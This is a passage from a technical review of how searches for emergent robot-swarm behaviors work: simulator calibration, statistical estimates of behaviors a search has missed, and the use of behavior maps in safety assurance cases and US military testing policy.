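An engineer who wants a ring is happy if real robots form one more easily than simulated robots did. The same mismatch is a failure for an analyst listing unwanted behaviors, because handicapped simulated robots may be unable to produce a harmful pattern that the real ones can. The analyst could add a second simulator with better sensors and less noise than the real robots have, and investigate the behaviors that appear in either simulator.

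The process can also rule out hardware early. Before the Flockbots, the researchers tried lighter-than-air robots and small wheeled robots called SMARS. In simulation, air disturbances kept the lighter-than-air swarms from doing anything useful, and poor sensors did the same to the SMARS swarms, so the team moved on without months of physical trials.

### Eight robots and a calibrated search

Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues combined this process with novelty search in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (AAMAS 2025). They describe the work as the first physical test of behavior discovery for swarms. They used eight HeRo+ robots, an improved version of an educational robot, at about $80 each. Each robot has a one-bit sensor and a controller made up of four numbers, a forward speed and a turning rate for each of the two sensor readings.

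The team began by trying known controllers for cyclic pursuit, the evenly spaced rotating ring, and made a repair for each problem:

| Problem | Repair | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions jammed the wheels | A 3D-printed bump shield | Robot |
| The sensor reached only 25 cm and missed half the robots at that distance | A laser sensor with a range of 2 m | Robot |
| The wheel encoders often misread | Encoders moved and driven directly | Robot |
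| Fast robots did not sense others in time | Speed limits of 9 cm per second and 1.6 radians per second | Simulator |
| Simulated robots slid along walls and each other | Friction, adjusted until collisions looked right | Simulator |

The speed limits restricted the search to about 6% of the controllers the motors could execute. The motors can reach 20 cm per second and 3 radians per second, so the search covered about 45% of the range for each forward speed and 53% for each turning rate, and these fractions multiply across the controller's four numbers. This is reasonable if the deployed robots enforce the limits, but a software fault or a careless update could cause the swarm to run a controller that the search did not cover.

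To train an embedding, the team simulated 6,000 random controllers for 60 seconds each. Each training video had three 64 × 64 grayscale images from the last 30 seconds. They used SimCLR, a contrastive learning method that needs no human labels and treats all the other videos in a batch as negatives. The embedding represents each video as 512 numbers.

The team used 500 labeled test videos to measure how often an embedding placed two runs of the same behavior closer together than two runs of different behaviors. For cyclic pursuit, SimCLR did this 70% of the time and the five hand-written features did it 54% of the time. For dispersal, the rates were 72% and 67%, and for aggregation both were 75%.

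Each novelty search then tried 5,000 controllers, and k-medoids clustering picked ten representatives. For each descriptor, the table shows the average number of representatives per search across three searches. The label-trained embedding comes from Mattson and Brown's 2023 study.

| Behavior | Hand-written features | Label-trained embedding | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | 4.33 | 3.66 | 2.0 |
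| Cyclic pursuit | 0.66 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Dispersal | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Random | 5.0 | 4.33 | 5.0 |

Out of nine possible finds (three behaviors in each of three searches), searches using the hand-written features made five, those using the label-trained embedding six and those using SimCLR eight. With so few searches, only the result for dispersal stands out. Dispersal was mistaken for Random in 27% of comparisons with the hand-written features, against 19% with SimCLR, which may explain why clustering on the hand-written features never picked dispersal as a representative.

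### From simulation to the arena

The team took the 60 representatives from the hand-written features and SimCLR and excluded the 30 labeled Random. They ran the other 30 on the robots without adjusting the controllers, matching the simulated starting positions as closely as they could. For comparison, they also ran three SimCLR searches in the default simulator, which lacked the measured friction, the speed limits and the bump shield, and tried 18 controllers from those searches.

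| Simulator | Controllers tried | Worked at the first attempt | Worked within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 30 | 20 | 27 |
| Default | 18 | 4 | 5 |

The paper rounds 20 of 30 (about 67%) to 70%. The two groups also differ in their descriptors, since half of the 30 controllers came from searches with hand-written features and all 18 in the other group came from searches with SimCLR. The paper's breakdown by behavior allows a fairer comparison. All 15 SimCLR controllers from the calibrated simulator worked within three attempts, so the descriptor does not explain the advantage. The three failures must therefore have been controllers found with hand-written features.

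Calibration evidently helped a great deal, but the experiment does not show which part of it mattered, because the default simulator had none of the improvements. The count of 27 also overstates reliability, because a controller needed only one success in three attempts to be included. Seven of those controllers failed at least once before they worked, and an operator would need to know what the swarm did in the failed runs.

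### Were milling and wall following simulator artifacts?

The default simulator produced milling and wall following, which the calibrated one did not, and neither behavior worked on the real robots. Wall following failed because friction kept the robots from sliding along real walls. Milling led to many head-on collisions, and the real robots could not slip past each other as easily as the simulated ones did. The team concluded that both behaviors were artifacts of an imperfect simulator and that HeRo+ robots cannot achieve them.

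This is convincing for wall following. The arena walls were deliberately too low for the sensors to detect, so a robot could follow a wall only by sliding along it. The conclusion does not extend to robots that can sense walls or to arenas with very slippery walls.

The case against milling is weaker, as the other results from the default simulator suggest:

| Behavior | Controllers tried | Worked within three attempts |
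|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | 5 | 1 |
| Cyclic pursuit | 4 | 2 |
| Dispersal | 2 | 2 |
| Milling | 3 | 0 |
| Wall following | 3 | 0 |

This breakdown accounts for only 17 of the 18 controllers. Four of the five aggregation controllers failed, although the same robots gathered with all six aggregation controllers that SimCLR found in the calibrated simulator. If the robots could also mill, and milling controllers also worked one time in five, all three milling controllers would still fail about 51% of the time. Their failure shows that those three controllers relied on the simulator's errors, but another controller might make the robots mill.

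The robots may still be able to mill, even though the calibrated searches did not find milling. One of the three SimCLR searches did not find cyclic pursuit, and none of the searches with hand-written features found dispersal, yet the robots can do both. A team with only the hand-written features could have wrongly concluded that dispersal was impossible.

Much of the evidence that other robots have milled concerns a different behavior with the same name. Vega and colleagues use "milling" to mean cyclic pursuit, which the HeRo+ robots also achieved, rather than the looser rotation discussed here.

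Some evidence suggests that the looser kind of milling can work on real robots. Castro and colleagues' ten spherical robots milled, although a central computer gave them far more than one bit of visual information. In the Flockbot simulator, robots stopped when they hit another robot head-on, yet some settings still produced groups that rotated while colliding continually. Together, these cases suggest that collisions don't always prevent milling, but neither shows that a HeRo+ swarm could mill. The HeRo+ team has good evidence that its three milling controllers don't work, but not that every possible HeRo+ controller would fail.

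### Behaviors that only the robots would show

The team tested the reality gap in one direction. They tried discovered behaviors on physical robots but did not search the robots for behaviors that the simulator lacked. They also did not run the 30 controllers labeled Random on the robots, although any of these might have produced a pattern or a pile-up. At one minute each, those runs would have taken half an hour, plus the time to reset the robots.

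A full search would take much longer, since running 5,000 controllers for a minute each comes to about 83 hours of driving, not counting the time to charge batteries and return robots to their starting places. A smaller search is feasible, and researchers have evolved behaviors directly on physical swarms. *The Predicting Swarm* describes evolution running on board real Thymio II robots, which developed basic swarm behaviors and ways of manipulating objects. The method rewards robots for accurately predicting their own sensor readings. *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (2024) also uses this method, in both simple simulations and real-world experiments.

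That work shows that evolution on real swarms is practical, but its reward favors behavior the robots can predict. A search for hazards could instead reward behavior that differs between the simulator and the real robots. The analyst would run each controller in both from matching starts, compare the two descriptors, and breed from the controllers with the largest differences. Because sensor noise and chance also produce differences, the analyst would have to repeat the runs that differed most before attributing the differences to simulator error.

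## Estimating what a search has missed

A search can miss behaviors even in a simulator that matches the real robots exactly. Coverage, the share of cells filled, doesn't show how much a search has missed, because some of the empty cells may be out of reach for any controller. Engebraaten and colleagues filled an average of 2,031 of their 10,000 cells per search, but nobody knows how many of the 10,000 are reachable. If the number is 2,100, each search filled almost all the reachable cells, but if it is 8,000, each search missed about three-quarters of them.

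A map is complete only if it contains every behavior the swarm can produce. High coverage doesn't prove this, because merging neighboring cells usually raises coverage without adding any controllers. Even a full grid may be missing some behaviors.

### When the discovery curve levels off

A discovery curve plots the number of different behaviors found, or of cells filled, against the number of controllers tried. It usually rises steeply and then levels off. The plateau may mean that little is left to find, or only that the search is stuck.

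A novelty search can stall while its archive is still growing, so a growing archive is not proof of progress. In *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, Wiegand (2020) ran a simplified novelty search in a five-dimensional space without limits, so there was always somewhere new to go. The archive kept filling, but eventually the search only added points within the region it had already explored. All seven versions with a separate population reached this stage within 500 generations, while a version that picked parents directly from the archive took longer. Wiegand measured distances between the evolved numbers themselves instead of between behaviors, so the experiment does not show how often novelty search stalls on robots.

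### How long MAP-Elites takes to fill its cells

Some theoretical guarantees exist for problems much simpler than a swarm. Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, studied a basic version of MAP-Elites that evolves strings of n bits. The descriptor is the number of ones, and each cell covers k consecutive values, which makes (n + 1)/k cells. Mutation flips each bit with probability about 1/n.

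To fill an empty cell, the algorithm has to pick a parent from a neighboring cell and flip enough of its bits to cross the boundary. If k is 1, one flip is enough, and the expected time to fill all cells is at most of the order

n² log n

If k is 2 or more, the algorithm may need to flip k bits at once, and the order becomes

n / (√k × 4ᵏ × pᵏ)

Since p is about 1/n, this grows exponentially with k. For strings of 99 bits, the upper bound in Bossek and Sudholt's proof is about 277,000 trials for 100 cells of width 1, but about 8.5 billion for 20 cells of width 5. Fewer cells can take far longer to fill because each cell may keep a string far from the boundary that the search needs to cross. This happens when fitness is the number of ones, and Bossek and Sudholt proved that the actual time then grows at this rate.

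Filling every cell is also easier than finding the best solution in each. The middle cell contains an enormous number of strings, and if only one of them scores well, finding it can take exponential time. Similarly, a search could fill every cell of a harm map without finding the worst harm.

The proofs rely on every cell being reachable and on each filled cell having a known minimum chance of producing a string in the next one. Nobody has established either condition for a swarm, and that chance may be tiny or zero. A bit string also lands in the same cell every time, whereas a swarm controller may land in different cells in different runs. Later theory does not fill this gap. Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, proved that MAP-Elites can beat an ordinary evolutionary algorithm on two hard classes of problem, but their proofs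 concern the best solution found, not coverage.

### Whether novelty archives become uniform

Doncieux and colleagues asserted in *Novelty Search: A Theoretical Perspective* (2019) that novelty search behaves in the long run like uniform random search in behavior space. They checked their model on one classic experiment. In *BR-NS*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021) describe an archive that converged to a uniform sample in a maze, where walls limit the robot's final position. Qian, Xue and Wang still call the general claim a hypothesis.

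If it holds, a behavior that takes up 2% of the reachable behavior space would eventually account for about 2% of the search, even if only one controller in a million produces it. That would be a great advantage over random sampling. It would also mean the archive's proportions don't indicate how common a behavior is among controllers.

Uniformity can fail if the archive is too small to record where the search has been, because old regions then count as novel again. Salehi and colleagues propose detecting this by taking the population from an earlier generation and recomputing its novelty at later ones. Its average novelty should fall and stay low. If it starts at 4, falls to 1 and later returns to 3, the archive no longer represents that region well, and the search may be revisiting the same regions repeatedly.

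An unsuitable distance measure causes a different bias. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (2022) describes how exploration becomes uneven when the distance does not match the local structure of the behavior space. For example, two points on opposite sides of a maze wall are close in a straight line but far apart by any route a robot can take. The study found that a large enough archive could compensate by letting the search backtrack. Picking parents from the archive, as MAP-Elites does, made progress unreasonably slow.

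A swarm search may have both problems, and its designers usually don't know the shape of the reachable behavior space. The claim of uniformity also applies only to the long run. The swarm searches by Brown, Mattson and their colleagues stopped after 5,000 to 10,000 controllers, and the theory does not establish whether that is long enough.

### What random sampling can rule out

Independent random sampling is less efficient but gives clearer answers. The arithmetic for repeated runs of one controller also applies to random draws of controllers. If a behavior never appears in n draws, its share of the controller space is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 0.06% for 5,000 draws.

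A sample can easily miss rarer behaviors. If one controller in 10,000 produces a behavior, 5,000 draws will miss it 61% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 30,000 draws. At that rate, the 2014 grid would still contain about 19 such controllers.

The bound assumes that a person or program checks every run for the behavior. Someone who simulates 5,000 random controllers but watches only a random 20 of them can rule out only behaviors that more than about 14% of controllers produce. Mattson and Brown labeled 1,000 random controllers for the one-sensor robot, so if they would have recognized a behavior but never saw it, probably fewer than 0.3% of controllers produce it.

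The bound also applies to one behavior at a time. Suppose 20 different behaviors each have a share of 1 in 10,000. A sample of 5,000 controllers will miss about 12 of them on average. To estimate the combined share of everything unseen, statisticians use the Good-Turing formula:

chance that the next draw is new ≈ f₁/n

Here f₁ is the number of behaviors seen exactly once. If f₁ is 4 after 5,000 draws, the chance that the next draw shows a new behavior is about 4/5,000, or 0.08%. The next discovery would then take about 1,250 more draws on average.

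The formula works because any draw could have come last. If we set aside one draw at random, its behavior will be missing from the rest of the sample only if it is one of the four behaviors seen once. In the example with 20 rare behaviors, about six would appear exactly once, which gives an estimate of 0.12%, equal to the combined share of the 12 unseen behaviors.

A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many behaviors remain unseen:

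unseen behaviors ≈ f₁² / (2f₂)

where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. Suppose a sample of 5,000 contains 12 behaviors, of which four appeared once and two appeared twice. The estimate is four unseen behaviors and 16 in total. A further formula predicts that another 5,000 draws would reveal about 2.5 of the missing four.

### Software testing as a search for species

In *STADS*, Marcel Böhme (2018) applied these formulas to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. He compares a tester to an ecologist surveying a rain forest. Each input is an animal, and its path through the program is its species. For a swarm, each simulated run would be an animal, and the group's behavior would be its species.

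Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, argues that the species formulas don't require a system to respond smoothly to changes, because they use only the counts of rare species. Böhme is replying to engineers' long-standing doubt that tests can support conclusions about untested cases. A few tests of a bridge reveal a lot about the loads in between because it responds smoothly to load, but software can change its behavior abruptly. Formulas that don't require smoothness are also attractive for swarms, where a small change to a controller can produce a very different pattern.

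In one of Böhme's examples, a popular fuzzer called AFL tested an image-processing library for a week:

| Time | Inputs tried | Paths seen once | Chance that the next input finds a new path | Estimated share of paths found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million | 77.6% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million | 97.9% |

The time since the last discovery was a much less reliable guide. It was about 18 minutes at the first reading and 31 seconds at the second, although new paths had become much rarer by then.

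The example also shows that the estimated total can be far off. At 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, and the Chao1 estimate of the total was about 6,370. After a week, it had found 5,392, and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. If the later estimate is right, AFL had already found about 91% of the paths at 12 hours, rather than the 77.6% implied by the earlier one.

Böhme's two papers also limit such estimates to errors that the tester can recognize and inputs that the fuzzer can generate. If a fault appears only when a phone's battery is low, and the fuzzer can't simulate that, no number of tests will reveal it.

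### Why evolutionary search breaks the formulas

The formulas assume that draws are independent and that each species keeps the same chance of appearing. Evolutionary search breaks both assumptions because it breeds new controllers from earlier ones. Suppose novelty search finds one controller that makes the robots form a moving line. The controller scores well for novelty, so the search breeds from it, and soon the log contains 40 such controllers. These may all come from one lucky find, so they don't show that the behavior is fairly common, as 40 sightings in a random sample would.

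If the search breeds from every discovery in this way, no behavior will remain seen only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance of finding a new behavior is then zero, even if the search has explored only a small part of the controller space. Clustering can also make the estimate misleading. Mattson and colleagues saw "perimeter" once among 2,160 representatives of mixed swarms, but many of those representatives came from the same archives, so 1/2,160 does not estimate anything useful.

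Fuzzers like AFL have the same problem, because they keep inputs that reach new code and mutate them further. Researchers call the resulting error adaptive bias. In Böhme's example, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes, and the formula predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes. The actual figure was 83.3%, because AFL had found inputs that reached a new part of the program.

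*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for random testing systematically and substantially underestimate the remaining risk in an adaptive search. An engineer who uses them to decide when to stop might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

Liyanage, Lee and colleagues developed a partial remedy in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024). A fuzzer's behavior changes little within a short stretch of testing, so they took many such stretches, shuffled the order of the tests in each, and applied the usual formulas as if the tests were random. They then extrapolated from these estimates to predict the rate of future discoveries. In week-long tests, their prediction errors were at least ten times smaller than the standard method's for four of five programs. Swarm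 searches may be too short for this approach, since they try thousands of controllers, while a fuzzer tries millions of inputs.

Estimating the total coverage that a fuzzer can reach is still an open problem. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (2026), Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which the estimates tended to be too low. They plan to compare adaptive fuzzers with purely random ones and to test the estimators on artificial programs whose reachable coverage is known. But *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing*, another 2026 paper by Attanayake and colleagues, describes existing estimates as inaccurate, unstable and often too high. An analyst therefore can't correct the estimates by adding a safety margin in one direction.

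In the main swarm discovery studies, Brown, Mattson and their colleagues count the behaviors they found but don't estimate how many they missed. Some of their random samples allow a rough estimate. Exactly one of Mattson and Brown's 160 random two-sensor controllers produced the concave path, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next random controller shows a new behavior is at least 0.6%. With so few draws, the true chance could be several times higher or lower.

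### What a report of a search could state

None of these sources sets a reporting standard for swarm searches. The following proposal is an inference from them about what a reader would need to judge how much a search may have missed:

1. The sampling distribution, meaning the range of every controller setting and the way the simulator chose starting positions. Suppose one controller in 10,000 produces a behavior, and all of those controllers lie within the 6% of the space that Mattson and colleagues' speed limits allowed. The behavior's share of the restricted space is then about 1 in 600.
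2. The descriptor, the cell boundaries, the rule for deciding that two runs show different behaviors, and the number of runs that a person or program checked against that rule.
3. The number of independent searches and of runs per controller, along with the number of searches that found each behavior.
4. A random baseline with the same simulation budget and the same labeling rule. The unseen-event formulas apply directly only to this sample. It also shows whether the search was worth running, since random sampling found more behaviors than novelty search did with ResNet18.
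5. Discovery curves for the search and the baseline, with the number of behaviors seen once and twice in the baseline.

The last item requires a log of every run, not just an archive. *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018) used a separate database alongside the archive in its novelty search over the dynamics of computing devices.

An analyst can also avoid adaptive bias by repeating the search with different random seeds and treating each search as a single draw that contains several behaviors. These searches are independent, even though the controllers within a search depend on each other. If three behaviors each appear in only one of 20 searches, a 21st search should find about 3/20, or 0.15, new behaviors on average. This estimate applies only to another search of the same kind.

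Researchers could test such estimates on the one-bit robot, much as Attanayake and colleagues plan to do with artificial programs. Running all 194,481 controllers in the 2014 grid once, from recorded starting positions, would take about 1% of the simulations that Gauci and colleagues used. Labeling those runs with a fixed rule would give a known total of behaviors among them. Researchers could then limit a search to a few thousand of the runs and compare its estimate with that total.

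## Using behavior maps as assurance evidence

A well-documented search doesn't by itself show that a swarm is fit for use. Engineers also have to connect its results to a particular controller, place and task, which they do in an assurance case, the structured argument for putting a system into use.

### Claims, evidence and reasoning

A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false, such as "the robots will keep the fire exit clear". Evidence is a record of tests, simulations, proofs or expert reviews, and the reasoning explains why that evidence supports the claim. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises engineers to break a broad claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough for concrete evidence to support it. It also recommends recording "defeaters", challenges that could undermine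 the argument.

Suppose a team simulates a swarm for 1,000 evenings and the exit stays clear every time. This supports a claim about the real building only if the simulated robots move like the real ones and the simulated evenings include the crowds and furniture they will meet. A trolley in the corridor that the simulations left out could invalidate the argument, even if the simulations contain no errors.

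### What a map can support directly

"These robots can do X" and "this swarm will never do Y" need different evidence. If Φ maps a controller c and an environment e to a behavior, the two claims are:

- For some c and some e, Φ(c, e) = X.
- For the deployed controller c₀ and every e that occurs in use, Φ(c₀, e) ≠ Y.

A single run can prove that a swarm is capable of a behavior. For example, eight HeRo+ robots dispersed in Mattson and colleagues' arena, which showed that such robots can disperse. But no number of runs can prove that a swarm will never produce a behavior, because the robots can start in endlessly many positions. If the behavior is absent from enough runs, they can only support an upper limit on how often it is likely to happen.

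| Claim | What a behavior map contributes |
|---|---|
| These robots can form a ring | Proof, once a physical run confirms it |
| No controller can make these robots block the exit | Disproof, if the map contains a confirmed example; otherwise weak support |
| This swarm will never block the exit | Disproof, if the example uses the deployed controller; never proof |
| This swarm blocks the exit on fewer than 1% of evenings | Almost nothing, unless someone ran the deployed controller many times |

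A map of 10,000 controllers, each run once, contains at most one run of the controller an operator will deploy. If that run was harmless, it rules out only failure rates above 95%, at 95% confidence. The other 9,999 runs are evidence about that controller only if similar controllers behave alike, and Kumar and colleagues' simulated flocks showed that this is not a safe assumption.

### When the other controllers matter

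A map of many controllers is more useful if the deployed controller may change. After a software update, for example, engineers can use the map to identify hazards to test for, although the new controller still needs its own tests.

A robot that learns in use also changes its controller, often in small steps. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces, which might affect how it drives on other brown ground. Test results from before the change describe only the earlier controller. An analyst could prepare for such changes by generating several thousand small variations of the approved controller and recording how many produce a hazard. Doncieux and colleagues measured evolvability in much the same way.

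Some faults also have the same effect as changing the controller. If the left wheel of every robot runs at half speed, the 2014 gathering controller [−0.7, −1, 1, −1] in effect becomes [−0.35, −1, 0.5, −1], which is another point in the same controller space. If every sensor sticks at 0, it becomes [−0.7, −1, −0.7, −1], and the robots reverse in circles without reacting to each other. Mattson and Brown's filter would discard that controller, so a map made with the filter would leave out the behavior caused by a realistic fault. A map of identical robots also doesn't cover swarms in which only some robots are faulty.

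An operator who can choose from a repertoire may use any controller in it. Engebraaten and colleagues' repertoires held about 2,031 controllers each. Giving every controller in one repertoire the 299 clean runs needed to rule out a 1% failure rate would take about 607,000 runs. Approving only 20 controllers would reduce that to 5,980.

### AERoS and the robot cloakroom

In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) set out a process for building an assurance case for a swarm. They observe that existing robot safety standards cover individual robots but not hazards that arise from the whole group. AERoS adapts AMLAS, an assurance method for systems that use machine learning, which the guidebook recommends.

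The example is a swarm that stores and returns jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. The table lists the six stages and where a behavior search could contribute to each.

| Stage | What the team produces | What a behavior search could add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | A list of hazards, such as robots blocking an important path | Group patterns that nobody had listed as hazards |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable limits on the swarm | Examples that break the intent of the limits without breaking the limits |
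| 3. Data management | Test environments and measurements | Varied layouts and starting arrangements |
| 4. Behavior design | A controller that meets the requirements | Candidate controllers |
| 5. Verification | Test scenarios and a log of results | Scenarios in which the chosen controller fails |
| 6. Deployment | Tests on real robots, and a log of expected differences from earlier tests | Early signs of trouble for a monitor to detect |

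The last column is inferred from the stages. Abeywickrama and colleagues accept evolved controllers at the fourth stage, but they don't mention novelty search or quality-diversity search, or propose charting what else a swarm could do. Each stage ends with a written argument based on its results, and the six arguments form the safety case.

In the example requirements, robots must stay below 0.25 m per second within 3 m of a guest. Fewer than 10% of them may stand still outside the delivery area at any time, and a robot counts as standing still once it has not moved for more than 10 seconds. Across 1,000 seconds without faults, robots may come within 2 m of a person fewer than ten times in total.

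A ring of robots rotating slowly 2.5 m from a guest would meet all of these limits, because no robot would be too fast, too close or stationary. But the ring could stand between the guest and the exit. Rotating rings are among the best-known swarm behaviors, so an analyst with a behavior map would have good reason to ask about them at the second stage. The team could then add a requirement that guests always have a clear way out.

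Other requirements would be hard to test. A healthy swarm must have fewer than one collision a day at more than 0.5 m per second, and that rate must rise by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose communication. If a healthy swarm averaged 0.5 such collisions a day, testers would have to distinguish that rate from 0.5005. That would take more than ten million simulated days with the fault and as many without it.

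A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the team checked all but one of them in a simulation of a 4 m × 4 m laboratory. Abeywickrama and colleagues say they have not yet worked through the entire process for any single swarm.

### Four ways to check a fire exit

In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues then applied several kinds of test to part of the cloakroom task. They call this a corroborative approach because agreement between methods should give more confidence than a single method.

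Five robots searched a 3.7 m × 3.7 m arena for three carriers and took them to a delivery area. They moved by random walk and avoided obstacles. The main requirement was that no robot enter the "red zone", an 85 × 185 cm area in front of the fire exit. Only one robot at a time was allowed in the "amber zone", a 50 cm buffer around the red zone.

The team ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one and five with physical robots. Each trial lasted 200 seconds. They also built a mathematical model in which robots switch between searching, picking up, dropping off and avoiding collisions. They used the model checker PRISM to examine every possible run of that model, which they could not do with a set of trials.

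All four methods showed that the swarm broke the fire-exit rule. PRISM produced a sequence of events in which a robot had entered the red zone by time step 11. The detailed simulator and the physical robots differed considerably in how long the violations lasted:

| Situation | Detailed simulator | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
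| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The simulation therefore correctly predicted that the rule fails but underestimated how badly. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that measuring the difference properly would take many more physical trials. An assurance case based on the simulated durations would have understated the hazard.

The agreement is also weaker evidence than four separate methods would normally provide. The team took the mathematical model's probabilities from the simulations, so PRISM checked every run of a model that already reflected the simulators' errors. They also averaged the simulated data over all trials and sorted the probabilities into five levels, so a pattern that appeared in only one of 1,000 trials would hardly affect the model.

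This was also an easy fault to find. The red zone covers about 11% of the floor, and the robots weren't programmed to avoid it. If five robots spread evenly over the arena, at least one would be in the zone for roughly 90 of the 200 seconds. The study shows that the methods can detect a predictable violation, but it doesn't test whether they would reveal an unexpected pattern. The team suggested marking the exit with a Bluetooth beacon and programming the robots to avoid it, but had not yet tested that fix.

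### Proofs for swarms of any size

Most model checking covers a fixed number of robots. A rule that keeps ten flying robots in formation may fail when an eleventh joins, so a proof for ten is not enough if the swarm's size can vary. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) presents a method that covers every swarm above a certain size.

They call a property emergent if there is a threshold t such that every swarm of t or more robots has it. Their procedure has four steps:

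1. Build a simplified model that follows a few robots individually. For all the others, record which states are occupied but not how many robots are in each.
2. Trace the possible sequences of events, and stop following a sequence once it has repeated the same cycle often enough.
3. Count the robots needed to carry out the most demanding sequence. This gives t.
4. Check a swarm of exactly t robots with an ordinary model checker.

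The third step guarantees that the result is the same for every swarm of t or more robots, so checking one of them is enough. Smaller swarms may still behave differently.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this to a rule called Beta, which is meant to keep robots together. The arena was a 5 × 5 grid whose opposite edges join, and each robot could sense one cell in every direction. They asked whether every robot knows that it will eventually be permanently connected to every other robot. The threshold was 16 robots, and the property failed for every swarm of that size or larger. The robots may still gather, but the model allows at least one run in which a later separation always remains possible.

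The proof covers every swarm size above 16, and no behavior map could support a conclusion about infinitely many sizes. However, the proof is about a simplified swarm in which all robots act at the same moment and space consists of 25 cells. Since the result must also apply to 100 robots on those cells, the model has to let robots share a cell. Real robots can't do that, and collisions can determine which pattern forms, as they did when milling failed on the HeRo+ robots.

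Model checking also requires someone to state the property beforehand. A search can find a pattern nobody has named, and a model checker can then test whether larger swarms produce it too. Kouvaros and Lomuscio similarly suggest using simulations of small swarms to find a behavior, then using their method to check whether it persists in larger ones.

### What US military policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets rules for weapons with autonomous functions. A weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must generally approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

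The directive requires realistic testing that includes "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". Testers must also confirm that a weapon's AI algorithms can be reprogrammed quickly on new data. After software changes, they must identify any new operating states and check that critical safety features still work. The military organization that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that require more testing.

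These rules do not specify how to find unanticipated emergent behavior. The 2025 guidebook offers more practical advice and recommends applying the same principles to unarmed autonomous systems. It warns that the usual procurement process assumes a system stays the same after deployment, but an autonomous system may show emergent behavior as conditions change. It also estimates that such a system could face billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, threats and other factors.

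Neither novelty search nor quality-diversity search is among the 29 methods that the guidebook lists. Two of the listed methods come close:

- **Experimentation** exposes a system to varied and extreme situations in order to discover unknown behavior rather than confirm a specification.
- **Automated outlier search and boundary testing** looks through simulations for unusual results and for places where a small change in conditions has a large effect.

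The outlier search studies one system under many conditions, so it is closer to the search for test environments than to behavior discovery. It could also miss a harmful pattern that forms in every run, because that pattern would not be an outlier. Novelty search avoids this problem by collecting different behaviors whether they are common or rare. A program that already performs outlier searches could keep its simulator, add a behavior descriptor, and save the most harmful run in each cell of the behavior map.

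The directive is under revision. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the directive's latest update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a June 5, 2026, presidential memorandum that ordered a new version within 90 days and annual reviews after that. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego was concerned about the "compressed" schedule. The revision was still pending on July 24, when Tan (2026) argued for a narrower update in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The deadline was September 3, but it is unclear whether the department met it or kept the wording on emergent behavior.

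### The case for and against using maps

The best argument for behavior maps is that the search can reveal unfamiliar patterns, while most other methods begin with a hazard someone has already thought of. Requirement tests and model checkers, for example, both need a stated property. An engineer can check an unfamiliar pattern by running the same controller again, so a confirmed bad example is much stronger evidence than an empty cell, where the search found nothing.

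One argument against behavior maps is that they use simulations that could have tested the deployed controller. Ten thousand runs of one controller without a failure, under conditions representative of its use, would put an upper bound of about 0.03% on its failure rate at 95% confidence. If a swarm's controller will never change, most of the simulations should therefore test that controller.

A map can also create false confidence. An official who sees no dangerous cells may conclude that the swarm is safe, even though the search may have missed a dangerous behavior or the descriptor may have hidden it. The searches by Brown, Mattson and their colleagues went no further than simulation or laboratory robots, and both cloakroom papers describe laboratory arenas. None of these studies reports a fielded swarm whose approval relied on a behavior map, so they provide no operating record for checking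 such conclusions.

An adversary weakens the argument further, because test results give failure rates for conditions that arise by chance. Steinberg and Solovey's ring with one robot in the middle is very unlikely to form from a random start, but a person who can pick up the robots could arrange it in minutes. Using a decoy would be even easier. An operator could steer Johnson and Brown's simulated robots by moving a target, and anyone else with a suitable object could do the same.

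In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department was preventing manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. Here, the worst result an opponent can cause matters more than the average failure rate. Analysts can search over factors an opponent controls, such as decoys, obstacles and radio interference, and score each scenario by harm. But the Department of Defense's guidebook cautions that assumptions about an adversary may not match real threats. An attacker could also use the resulting map, so its owner would have to restrict access.

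### A sample argument for a patrol swarm

In an invented example, 12 small robots patrol a fenced yard at night, all running the same fixed controller. Ambulances use the yard's only gate. The operator wants to claim that the swarm will block the gate for more than 30 seconds on fewer than 1% of nights.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
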